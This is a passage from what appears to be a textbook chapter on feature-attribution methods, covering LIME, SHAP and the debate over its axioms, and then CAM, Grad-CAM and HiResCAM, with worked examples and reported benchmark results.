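LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits such a model directly. It switches random sets of features off, runs the original model on each altered input and fits a linear regression to the results. The regression gives more weight to altered inputs that are close to the original, and a penalty keeps the explanation simple. Switching a feature off means setting a word's count to zero in a text, or replacing a patch with the average of the neighbouring pixels in an image.

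If each removal halves an altered input's weight in the two-input network, the weights are 1 for the full input, 0.5 for each input with one feature and 0.25 for the baseline. Without a penalty, the regression gives x1 a coefficient of 0.667 and x2 a coefficient of 0.167, with a constant of 0.222. These add up to 1.056 instead of the true output of 1, because the four points don't lie on a plane and a linear fit can't pass through all of them. Other weights would give other coefficients, and the choice of weights in LIME is a matter of judgement.

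Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP, share this additive form. The other three already used Shapley values: Shapley regression values, which retrain a linear model on every subset of the features; Shapley sampling values, which avoid the retraining by filling in absent features from the training data; and the closely related Quantitative Input Influence. The six methods share only the form of the explanation and can still give quite different numbers.

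### The uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee propose three properties for choosing among additive explanations:

- Local accuracy: the attributions and φ0 add up to the model's output. This is completeness under another name.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the original input gets an attribution of zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, the feature's attribution must not fall.

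By their theorem, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME, with its hand-chosen weights, must therefore violate local accuracy or consistency, as it did above.

Consistency requires any two functions with the same outputs at all four corners of the rectangle to receive the same attributions, even if they differ elsewhere. The function x1 + x2 - x1·x2 matches the two-input network at the corners, but integrated gradients gives (0.75, 0.25) for the function and (0.667, 0.333) for the network because the two differ along the diagonal. Whether that is a fault depends on whether one thinks an explanation should account for what happens between "present" and "absent".

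The theorem also needs an assumption that Lundberg and Lee left out. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a fixed order of arrival satisfies all three properties. In the two-input network, always letting x1 arrive first gives (1, 0), which is locally accurate and consistent but isn't the Shapley value. A symmetry axiom, which requires equal attributions for features that contribute equally, rules this out. Shapley values satisfy this axiom, so adding it repairs the theorem. Lundberg and Lee (2016) had listed symmetry in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, but a year later they claimed that it was redundant.

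A more serious limitation is that the theorem takes the payoff v(S) as given. There are many ways to define a model's output when some features are absent, and each gives its own unique Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore consider the uniqueness result "meaningless" as an argument for any particular version.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, also question the Shapley value's additivity axiom, which requires the attributions for a sum of two games to equal the sum of their separate attributions. This suits models that add up their inputs but can be uninformative for others. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, and absent features are averaged out, the payoff is zero until the last feature is added, so all features get equal credit whatever their values.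 For x1·x2 at (10, 0.1), each feature gets 0.5.

### The Shapley kernel

The Shapley value is an average, and an average is also the number that minimises a sum of squared errors. Lundberg and Lee used this link to find weights with which LIME's regression gives exactly the Shapley values. They drop the penalty and weight each set of s present features by

(M - 1) / [(M choose s) × s × (M - s)].

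With four features, a set of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a set of two gets 0.125. The empty set and the full set get infinite weight, which forces the explanation to match the model exactly at both. LIME gives little weight to inputs with nearly everything removed, but the SHAP kernel gives them as much weight as inputs with nearly everything present.

In the two-input network, the infinite weights require φ0 = 0 and φ1 + φ2 = 1. The regression then fits the remaining two outputs, 1 for x1 alone and 0.5 for x2 alone, as closely as possible. These outputs sum to 1.5, which is 0.5 more than the constraint allows. Because they have equal weight, each coefficient is 0.25 lower than its output, giving φ1 = 0.75 and φ2 = 0.25.

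Kernel SHAP is this regression on a random sample of sets. On two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used 3 of 100, it reached a given accuracy with fewer runs of the model than sampling orders of arrival did. (Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with people's own explanations of simple models, in a study that a later chapter covers.)

### From the definition to the computed number

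SHAP's payoff is a conditional average:

v(S) = average of f(X) over inputs X that match the explained input on the features in S.

When no features are known, the model's expected output is its average output, so SHAP values explain why a particular output differs from the average. They are rarely computed exactly. Lundberg and Lee describe two optional simplifications. The first assumes that features are independent, so that absent features can be drawn from the data regardless of the known ones. The second also assumes that the model is linear, so that a single run with absent features set to their average values can replace an average over many runs.

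Suppose half of the data for the two-input network lies at (0, 0) and half at (1, 0.5). The table shows how each simplification affects the explanation at (1, 0.5), where the output is 1.

| Treatment of absent features | Nothing known | x1 known | x2 known | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional average (the definition) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Assuming independence | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | (0.375, 0.125) |
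| Assuming linearity too | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | (0.125, 0.125) |

In this dataset each input determines the other, so by the definition they share the credit equally. Assuming the inputs are independent means running the network at (0, 0.5), which never occurs in the data. Assuming the network is linear also changes the total credit, because its output at the average input is 0.75, which differs from its average output.

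The remaining approximation is sampling. An image of 784 pixels has 2^784 subsets of its pixels, about 10^236, and Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain one handwritten digit. Software usually also averages over a small background sample instead of the full dataset, so two people who run SHAP on the same model and input can get different numbers if they choose different backgrounds.

Restricting the type of model makes the computation faster. Linear SHAP assumes independent features and assigns each one wi × (xi - average of xi), without sampling sets. Deep SHAP works backwards through a neural network as DeepLIFT does, but derives each component's multiplier from that component's own Shapley values. Because a ReLU has only one input, that input gets all the credit for the change in its output. With the baseline (0, 0), Deep SHAP therefore gives the two-input network attributions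 of (0.667, 0.333), which match DeepLIFT's but differ from the Shapley values of the whole network.

Because Deep SHAP works component by component, its result also depends on the order of multiplication, as AttnLRP's does. Sundararajan and Najmi show that for x1·x2·x3, with every input at 1 and a baseline of zero, Deep SHAP gives 1/2 to the input that the network multiplies last and 1/4 to each of the others. The Shapley value of the whole function gives each input 1/3.

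TreeSHAP is a fast algorithm for decision trees and forests. Its original version estimated the conditional averages from the number of training examples that reached each leaf. For other large models, *FastSHAP* (2021) trains a second network to predict Shapley values in one forward pass, which adds the second network's errors to those of the other approximations.

### Averaging over absent features or conditioning on the rest

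The longest argument about SHAP is over how to fill in absent features, the choice between the first two rows of the table above. Conditional SHAP uses values that fit the known features, while marginal SHAP, also called interventional, draws values from the data regardless of the known features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two give the same results only when the features are independent, which is rare in real data. Kumar and colleagues add that Kernel SHAP is defined as conditional but computes the marginal version.

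The clearest test case comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Two features are always equal, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model returns the first and ignores the second: f(x1, x2) = x1. At (1, 1) the payoffs are:

| Features known | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 0.5 |
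| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0) |

Conditional SHAP gives the ignored copy half of the credit, because knowing x2 reveals x1. Marginal SHAP gives it none.

Janzing and colleagues think the marginal version is right. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers fed into the program. However the real features affect one another, it is the numbers that cause the program's output. To find the effect of one number, one should set it by hand and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, which is marginal averaging. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's independence assumption accidentally produced the correct quantity, and attempts to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates make it worse.

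They also ran experiments on linear models, using simulated data and measurements from smartphone sensors, and found that marginal SHAP had smaller errors than conditional SHAP. This is weak support for marginal SHAP because they measured the errors against wi × (xi - average of xi), which marginal SHAP gives for a linear model by definition. The experiments mostly show how far conditional SHAP departs from that value.

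Sundararajan and Najmi object to the conditional version for similar reasons and add a practical one. If every measurement of a patient is unique in the training data, then fixing any one of them leaves only that patient to average over. The first feature fixed therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over all orders gives every feature the same attribution. They saw this with a linear model that predicted the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. The model did not use seven of its ten features, yet conditional SHAP gave them nonzero attributions, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten attributions identical. Counting similar patients as matches helped, but the results then depended on how similar the patients had to be.

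Their alternative, Baseline Shapley, replaces absent features with the values of one chosen baseline. This is the version used for (0.75, 0.25) at the start of this chapter. They proved that it is the only method that satisfies a longer list of axioms about the model itself, rather than about the payoff. Someone explaining a refused loan could choose a baseline with the same age as the applicant, so that age, which the applicant can't change, gets no credit. The drawback is that the explanation depends on the choice of baseline, as it does with integrated gradients.

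One of their weaker objections is that averaging can treat symmetric features unequally. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each either 1 or 2. If the first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 10%, then when both are 2, the first gets 0.1 and the second 0.9. Janzing and colleagues reply, convincingly, that this is sensible because the unusual value explains more of the difference from the model's average output.

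Conditioning can still be useful. A lender's model might not use race but might use a postcode that stands in for it. Marginal SHAP would give race a score of zero, whereas conditional SHAP can reveal the connection. Kumar and colleagues relate this to work by Adler and others on auditing models for indirect influence. They call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22" because each has a serious problem.

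Conditional Shapley values depend on which features are included. Suppose a model multiplies two independent coin flips, A and B. When both are 1, each gets a value of 0.375. Adding C, an exact copy of B, doesn't change the model's behaviour on real data, but A's value rises to 0.417 while B and C get 0.167 each. An audit of B alone would therefore report less than half its former influence. One proposed remedy, asymmetric Shapley values, uses only orderings that place causes before their effects. This would restore the original values if C were known to result from B, but the analyst may not have that causal knowledge.

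The marginal version runs the model on combinations of feature values that can't occur. If a third feature is always the product of the first two, replacing it separately produces an input unlike anything in training, and the model's output there may be arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and others exploited this with models that discriminated on real data but not on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

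The marginal version seems the better choice for faithfulness in the sense of the first chapter, because a feature that the model ignores plays no part in its computation. But marginal SHAP can't answer questions about proxies, which concern the data as well as the model. Neither version tells people what to change. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score of 2 - (x - 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A person with x = 1 has the highest possible score and a SHAP value of +2, but raising x would lower the score.

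### High scores for irrelevant features

A different criticism applies even when features are independent. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) compares SHAP with a logical definition of relevance. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, and which would lose that guarantee if any feature were dropped. In the two-input network at (1, 0.5), with inputs limited to values from 0 to 1, fixing x1 at 1 guarantees an output of 1. The second input is therefore irrelevant, although its Shapley value was 0.25.

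Their main example is a decision tree with four features, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if x1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. At (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0 and stays 0 if only x1 changes, but changing any one of the other three features flips it. x1 is irrelevant here because the output is 0 whenever the other three features are 0. Yet x1 has the largest SHAP value in magnitude, 0.172, while the others have -0.120 each.

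Over all 16 inputs, the average output is 3/16. Learning that x1 is 0 doubles the average to 3/8, because the output can be 1 only when x1 is 0, so x1 gets a positive score. Learning that the other features are 0 eventually brings the average down to 0. Marques-Silva and Huang argue that x1 plays no role in producing the 0 or in changing it. They therefore reject the reply that the signs of the scores resolve the problem by showing that x1 pushed towards 1 and the others towards the actual output.

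They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. That figure overstates how common the problem is, because each function has 16 inputs and a single misranking is enough to count it. Misrankings occurred in 105,184 of the 1,048,544 combinations of function and input, or about 10%. An irrelevant feature came first in only 0.16% of combinations. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for Boolean functions with any number of variables. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that other definitions of Shapley values exist by defending the one the critics used.

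A revised version of the argument in *Communications of the ACM*, also titled *Explainability is Not a Game*, gives a more striking example. A college predicts how many extracurricular activities each student takes part in. The prediction is always 1 for honours students. Without honours, it is 7 for urban arts students, 4 for non-urban arts students and 0 for everyone else. For an urban science student with honours, only honours status determines whether the prediction is 1. Yet honours status gets a SHAP value of exactly 0, while the urban background gets 0.083 and the field of study gets -0.5. The predictions were chosen so that the effects of honours status cancel, since it lowers the expected number for someone who might study arts and raises it for someone who studies science.

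These calculations are correct, but whether they refute SHAP depends on what it is used for. Relevance concerns what guarantees a prediction, whereas SHAP divides the difference between an output and the average output among the features, so the two can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey similarly regard disagreements between attribution methods in general as choices between axioms. But people often read a SHAP ranking as a list of what the decision depended on, and the examples are a fair warning against doing so, because the only feature that mattered can get a score of zero.

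The critics have since tried to repair SHAP. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue that Shapley values remain usable and propose a new definition of SHAP scores to avoid the flaws. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) mentions other proposed replacements, including power indices, which political scientists use to measure a voter's influence. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) still say that the current use of Shapley values provably lacks rigour.

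### A test inside a language model

Most of this debate concerns small functions with known formulas. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP on the internal features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They obtained these features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set, here 32,768. They trained two small classifiers, or probes, to judge from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to a probe's answer.

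They then changed the features in GPT-2 itself, one at a time, and measured the effect on its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful". The table compares SHAP scores with these effects for 116 features. A correlation of 1 would mean that SHAP ranked the features perfectly.

| Probe | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.256 | -0.054 (not significant) |
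| One hidden layer | 0.279 | -0.157 (not significant) |

SHAP therefore showed only weakly which features mattered, and did not reliably show whether they pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful". Integrated gradients did about as well. For the probe with a hidden layer, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated much more closely with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that they are right.

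In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences to change the sentiment at known places. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, SHAP distinguished the changed features from the others with a score of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the score was 0.520. They suspect that a deletion changes many features, each too slightly to detect.

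However, SHAP explained the probes, while the interventions measured GPT-2 itself. A probe can rely on a feature that GPT-2 hardly uses to predict the next word, so even a perfect explanation of the probe could fail this test. The low correlations therefore reflect both any error in SHAP and the difference between the probe and GPT-2. They also come from one layer of one small model on one task. The results still matter to anyone who uses SHAP on a probe to infer what drives a language model, because that inference failed here.

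## Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Most of the methods described so far score parts of the input directly. Class activation mapping (CAM) and its successor Grad-CAM instead score the cells of a grid deep inside an image network, then enlarge that grid to the size of the image. They produce smooth patches of colour rather than the scattered dots of a gradient saliency map.

### Stopping at a late layer

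Each cell of a feature map corresponds to a place in the image. Early feature maps have fine grids but respond to simple things such as edges. Later ones respond to parts of objects, as the DeconvNet pictures suggested, but their grids are coarser. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer produces a grid of 14 by 14 cells from a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The fully connected layers after it combine all the cells, so their units no longer correspond to places.

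Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) argue in *Grad-CAM* that the last convolutional layer should offer the best compromise between identifying what is in an image and locating it. Their maps for the class "tiger cat" got worse when they used earlier layers. However, a map from the last layer doesn't show which pixels produced the activation in each cell.

### CAM and the order of two sums

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAM for networks that end with global average pooling and a single linear layer. The pooling replaces each feature map from the last convolutional layer with the average of its cells, and the linear layer computes the logits from these averages.

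Let Ak(i, j) be the activation of feature map k at cell (i, j), let Z be the number of cells, and let wk be the weight from the average of map k to the class. Without a bias, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero, the logit is

S = sum over maps of wk × (1/Z) × [sum over cells of Ak(i, j)].

The order of the two sums doesn't matter, so this equals

S = (1/Z) × sum over cells of [sum over maps of wk·Ak(i, j)].

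The second bracket contains one number for each cell, and these numbers are the class activation map. Their average is the logit, so CAM divides the logit among the cells without approximation.

Suppose one 2-by-2 feature map responds to snouts and has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 0), while another responds to wheels and has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 4). Each map averages 1. If the weights for "dog" are 2 and -1, the logit is 1. The class activation map for "dog" has the rows (8, 0) and (0, -4), which also average 1. If the weights for "car" are -1 and 2, its map has the rows (-4, 0) and (0, 8). The maps for two classes can therefore differ sharply on the same image. Zhou and colleagues show this on a photograph of a domed building, where the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat part below.

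The derivation works only if every cell of a feature map has the same weight. VGG-16 does not meet this condition, because its first fully connected layer has separate weights for each cell and two more layers follow. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed the fully connected layers from several networks, added a convolutional layer and global average pooling, and trained the networks further. In most cases this lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

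Class activation mapping averages each feature map instead of taking its maximum because the average rises with every part of the object that the network detects, while the maximum depends only on the strongest cell. When the two methods were compared in the image classifier GoogLeNet, they classified images about equally well, but averaging located objects slightly better.

To locate an object with a class activation map, Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the largest connected region where the map exceeded 20% of its highest value. On 42.9% of the ImageNet test images, none of the network's five answers had both the correct class and a correct box. This error rate was 46.4% for the gradient saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues. A more elaborate rule for choosing boxes lowered the class activation maps' error to 37.1%, compared with 26.7% for a GoogLeNet trained on boxes.

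### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM removes the restriction on architecture by using gradients in place of the weights wk. It has five steps:

1. Run the network on the image, then compute the gradient of the class's logit with respect to every cell of every feature map in the chosen layer.
2. Average the gradient over the cells of each map. This gives one weight per map, αk = (1/Z) × sum over cells of ∂S/∂Ak(i, j).
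3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the results.
4. Apply ReLU to every cell.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by interpolation, and rescale its values to run from 0 to 1 for display.

Before the enlargement, the map is

L(i, j) = ReLU(α1·A1(i, j) + ... + αK·AK(i, j)).

On CAM's architecture, raising any cell of map k by one unit raises that map's average by 1/Z and changes the logit by wk/Z. The gradient is therefore wk/Z at every cell, and so is its average, αk. Grad-CAM's weights are thus CAM's weights divided by Z, a constant that disappears when the map is rescaled. In the snout and wheel example, the weights for "dog" are 0.5 and -0.25. The weighted sum has the rows (2, 0) and (0, -1), a quarter of the CAM values, and ReLU then sets the -1 to 0.

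Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other classes. Without it, the localisation error in one of their tests rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. But the ReLU also hides evidence against the class. To show that evidence, they reversed the sign of the gradients, which highlights regions whose removal should make the network more confident.

Grad-CAM works for any differentiable output, such as a word in a caption. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a question-answering network about the colour of a fire hydrant. The map for the answer "red" covered the red lower part, and the map for "yellow" covered the yellow cap.

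A 14-by-14 grid can't show fine detail, so the Grad-CAM paper also proposed Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged map, pixel by pixel, by the output of guided backpropagation. For "tiger cat", the result shows the cat's stripes, eyes and pointed ears. This detail comes entirely from guided backpropagation, which partly reproduces the image whichever class is being explained, so sharp stripes in the result are poor evidence that the network used them.

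### The original evaluation

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested how well Grad-CAM located objects in the ImageNet validation images. A prediction counted as wrong if either the class or the bounding box was wrong.

| Method | Localisation error, one answer | Localisation error, five answers | Classification error, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients on VGG-16 | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
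| CAM on a modified VGG-16 | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
| Grad-CAM on VGG-16 | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |

Grad-CAM clearly beat plain gradients, but it did not clearly beat CAM, which did better when the classifier was allowed five answers. Grad-CAM's main advantage over CAM was that it required no changes to the classifier and did not reduce its accuracy.

To test faithfulness, they covered patches of 2,510 photographs, measured how much the score changed and compared the resulting occlusion maps with each method's map. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than earlier methods, but 0.254 is a weak correlation on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Occlusion is also an imperfect standard, as the previous chapter showed.

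Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. Grad-CAM's maps for the dog and cat classes still covered the right animals, which they describe as robustness to adversarial noise. But each map is rescaled to its own highest value, so it shows where the evidence for a class is, not how strong it is. The map for "boxer", the dog's breed, therefore doesn't show that the probability of that class had fallen from 0.40 to about 10^-20.

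(Later chapters cover Grad-CAM's human studies, a classifier that confused doctors with nurses, and tests that randomise a network's weights.)

### What the averaging hides

On architectures other than CAM's, the gradient can differ from cell to cell, and step 2 discards the differences. For example, suppose a network has a single 2-by-2 feature map with top row (2, 1) and bottom row (3, 0), and its logit is the top-left cell minus the top-right cell, or 2 - 1 = 1. The gradient is 1 at the top-left cell, -1 at the top-right cell and 0 at the bottom two. Its average is 0, so Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by zero and returns a blank map.

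Grad-CAM can also highlight the wrong place. If the logit equals the value of the first cell, the average gradient is 0.25, and the map has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.75, 0). The brightest cell is in the bottom row, which has no effect on the logit.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this flaw and proposed a simple repair. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and only then adds up the maps:

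H(i, j) = sum over maps of ∂S/∂Ak(i, j) × Ak(i, j).

| Logit | Grad-CAM, before ReLU | HiResCAM, before ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| first cell minus second = 1 | (0, 0), (0, 0) | (2, -1), (0, 0) |
| first cell = 2 | (0.5, 0.25), (0.75, 0) | (2, 0), (0, 0) |

In both cases the HiResCAM cells add up to the logit. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM shows each cell's exact contribution when a network has a single fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer. There, each gradient is a weight of the final layer, so HiResCAM's products are the terms the network adds up to get the logit, apart from the bias.

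The proof doesn't cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. For these networks, HiResCAM is gradient times input applied to the feature maps, and it has the same problem with flat regions. Many common networks, including standard ResNets and DenseNets, have CAM's architecture. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps for them when applied at the last convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM's averaging does no harm there.

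To measure the difference, Draelos and Carin therefore had to remove the global average pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121. They computed the distance between each method's map and the true contributions of the cells. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM's distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero, but this follows from the proof and is not a separate finding.

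Grad-CAM's maps nevertheless overlapped the outlines of objects slightly better than HiResCAM's. Crowd workers who compared 250 pairs of maps also judged Grad-CAM's to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. For these networks, Grad-CAM's maps were therefore often more plausible than HiResCAM's, even though they were less faithful. Draelos and Carin use examples from a network that detects abnormalities in chest scans to show how this can mislead. For two lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall.

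### Variants with one weight per map

Most later methods keep one weight for each feature map but calculate it differently. In Grad-CAM++, each weight is a weighted average of the positive gradients, with coefficients that depend on higher derivatives. According to *FD-CAM* (2022), Grad-CAM++ explains images with several objects more faithfully than Grad-CAM, but the higher derivatives may be unstable to compute.

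*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) avoids gradients. It enlarges each feature map, uses it as a mask that dims the rest of the photograph, and runs the network on the result. The higher the class score, the more weight the feature map gets. Ablation-CAM instead sets one feature map at a time to zero and measures how far the score drops. Both methods need many runs of the network for a single explanation.

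### Highlights where the network has no access

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested these methods on a network that cannot use the bottom of an image. They took a version of VGG-16 whose last feature maps have 14 rows and permanently set to zero all the weights leading from the lowest nine rows into the first fully connected layer. The five remaining rows still depend on pixels some way below them, because convolutions overlap. They traced these connections back to the image and found that its lowest 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of its area, could not affect the output.

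After training on ImageNet, the network still classified images reasonably well, with 66.5% accuracy compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction.

They then made two sets of 100 test images. Each image shows one animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in the unusable part. For the first set, they joined the upper part of one ImageNet photograph to the lower part of another. For the second, they used the image generator DALL·E 3 to create pictures of one animal stacked on top of another.

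Their measure was the size of the part of the map in the unusable strip divided by the size of the whole map, where size is the square root of the sum of squared values. The table gives the averages, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
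| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A uniform map would score about 49, so the methods did favour the usable part. But any score above zero is an error, because the strip cannot have affected the output. Of the eight methods tested, only HiResCAM avoided the error. The other seven use one weight per feature map, so a filter that detects an animal in the upper part gets a high weight, and that same weight also highlights the animal in the lower part.

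Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a related theorem about an untrained network with one convolutional layer, random weights and no access to the lower half of the image. If the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the image isn't black, including in the lower half. This is weaker evidence than the experiment on the trained network. With random weights, the sum inside Grad-CAM's ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive, and the expected score is positive only because the ReLU sets negative sums to zero.

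### What one cell depends on

HiResCAM made the opposite error in the same experiment. Its enlarged maps were blank over the lowest 61% of the image, although only the lowest 24% was unable to affect the network's output. Pixels in more than a third of the image could therefore affect the output but never be highlighted.

The cause is the enlargement, which every method in this family uses. Stretching a 14-by-14 grid over an image 224 pixels wide assigns each cell a square about 16 pixels wide, but the cell depends on a much larger area, called its receptive field. Counting back through VGG-16's layers shows that a cell in the last convolutional layer can depend on a square 196 pixels wide, most of the width of the image. HiResCAM's guarantee therefore applies to cells, not to the pixels under them.

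The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that in the worst case, a map can entirely miss the pixel responsible for a prediction. It also describes class activation maps for DeepLab, a network that labels every pixel of an image. These maps show a checkerboard pattern even when the object is in one place, because DeepLab's receptive fields have that shape.

In ordinary networks, the assumption is less wrong than the figure of 196 pixels suggests, because the pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually have the most influence. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) uses this fact to improve the enlargement, spreading each cell's value over a bell-shaped area that matches the pixels that really influence it. This is more realistic than plain interpolation, but it still assumes the influence has the same shape everywhere, whatever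 the image contains.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps at its last layer. The standard ViT-B/16 cuts a photograph into 196 patches, represents each as a token, and computes the logits from an added class token. To apply Grad-CAM, one takes the tokens' vectors at some layer, drops the class token, arranges the other 196 vectors in a 14-by-14 grid, and treats each coordinate as a feature map. But attention mixes information from all the patches at every layer, so a token's position becomes a less reliable guide to what its vector represents.

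Grad-CAM also fails when applied to the patch tokens after the last attention layer. These tokens can no longer affect the logits, so their gradients are zero and the map is blank. A widely used software library therefore takes the vectors from just before that layer.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* compared Grad-CAM on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with outlines of the objects. The table shows how often the map's brightest point fell inside a box around the object, and how much of the map's total brightness fell inside the outline. Swin-B is a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, and EfficientViT-B2 uses linear attention, a form that takes less computation.

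| Network | Grad-CAM, brightest point in box | Grad-CAM++, brightest point in box | Grad-CAM, brightness inside outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 98% | 97% | 58% |
| ViT-B/16 | 93% | 49% | 56% |
| Swin-B | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 55% | 56% | 27% |
| Random map | 61% | 61% | 18% |

The first measure is easy to satisfy because the boxes are large and central. Grad-CAM scored perfectly on it with Swin-B, but by the second measure nearly half of the map's brightness fell outside the object. The benchmark paper suggests that Grad-CAM did poorly on EfficientViT because the model's linear attention lets every cell depend on the whole image. Small changes to a photograph also altered Grad-CAM's map about seven times as much on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50.

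Grad-CAM does worse on tests of how well it explains a prediction, which change the image, than on tests of how well it locates an object. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) removed pixels from photographs in order of importance and tracked the average probability of the predicted class. They also added the pixels to a blank or blurred image in the same order. If the ranking is good, the probability should fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second.

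| Method on ViT-B/16 | Removing pixels (lower is better) | Adding pixels (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 |
| LeGrad | 0.167 | 0.567 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 |

Grad-CAM scored worst on both measures among the methods Schinagl and colleagues tested, and it was also the worst on a transformer with larger patches. LeGrad, a 2025 method for transformers, uses the gradients of the attention weights. AHA, their own method, is a separate network that they trained to do well on these two measures, so its lead over the others is unsurprising.

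CAM methods designed for transformers seem to do better. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) tested two of them, AGCAM and BiCAM, by removing image patches in order of importance and then in reverse order. A good map should produce a large gap between the two results. On ImageNet the gap was 0.369 for AGCAM and 0.382 for BiCAM, compared with 0.340 for LRP and 0.269 for attention rollout.

Results for "Grad-CAM on a vision transformer" can be hard to compare because the phrase doesn't describe a single method. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places within each layer that could supply the feature maps, and two ways of averaging the gradients. With the 12 layers of ViT-B/16, this gives 144 combinations. For one photograph of a terrier, some of the maps covered the dog, while others covered the background or looked almost like negatives of the maps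 that covered the dog. Someone who tries several versions could easily pick the most convincing one, even without meaning to.

Wall and colleagues then examined 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a closely related method on transformers. Of these, 101 (58%) cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 26 (15%) either justified their version or cited earlier work that had adapted the method. Most did not fully describe how they had adapted it, so readers often can't tell which of the possible maps they are looking at.

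## Testing whether explanations depend on the weights

A heatmap may cover the dog in a photograph because the network relied on the dog, or because the method would highlight any central object with clear edges, whatever the network had learned. Researchers can't tell which from the map alone, but they can test it by replacing the network's weights and biases with random numbers. A map that reflects what the network has learned should then change.

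### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this minimum requirement into two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones. The cascading version started with the layer that produces the logits and worked down towards the input until all the learned weights had been replaced, which took 17 stages in the ImageNet classifier Inception v3. In the other version, they randomised a single layer and left the rest intact, to see which layers a map depends on. Each time, they compared the new map with the original for the same image.

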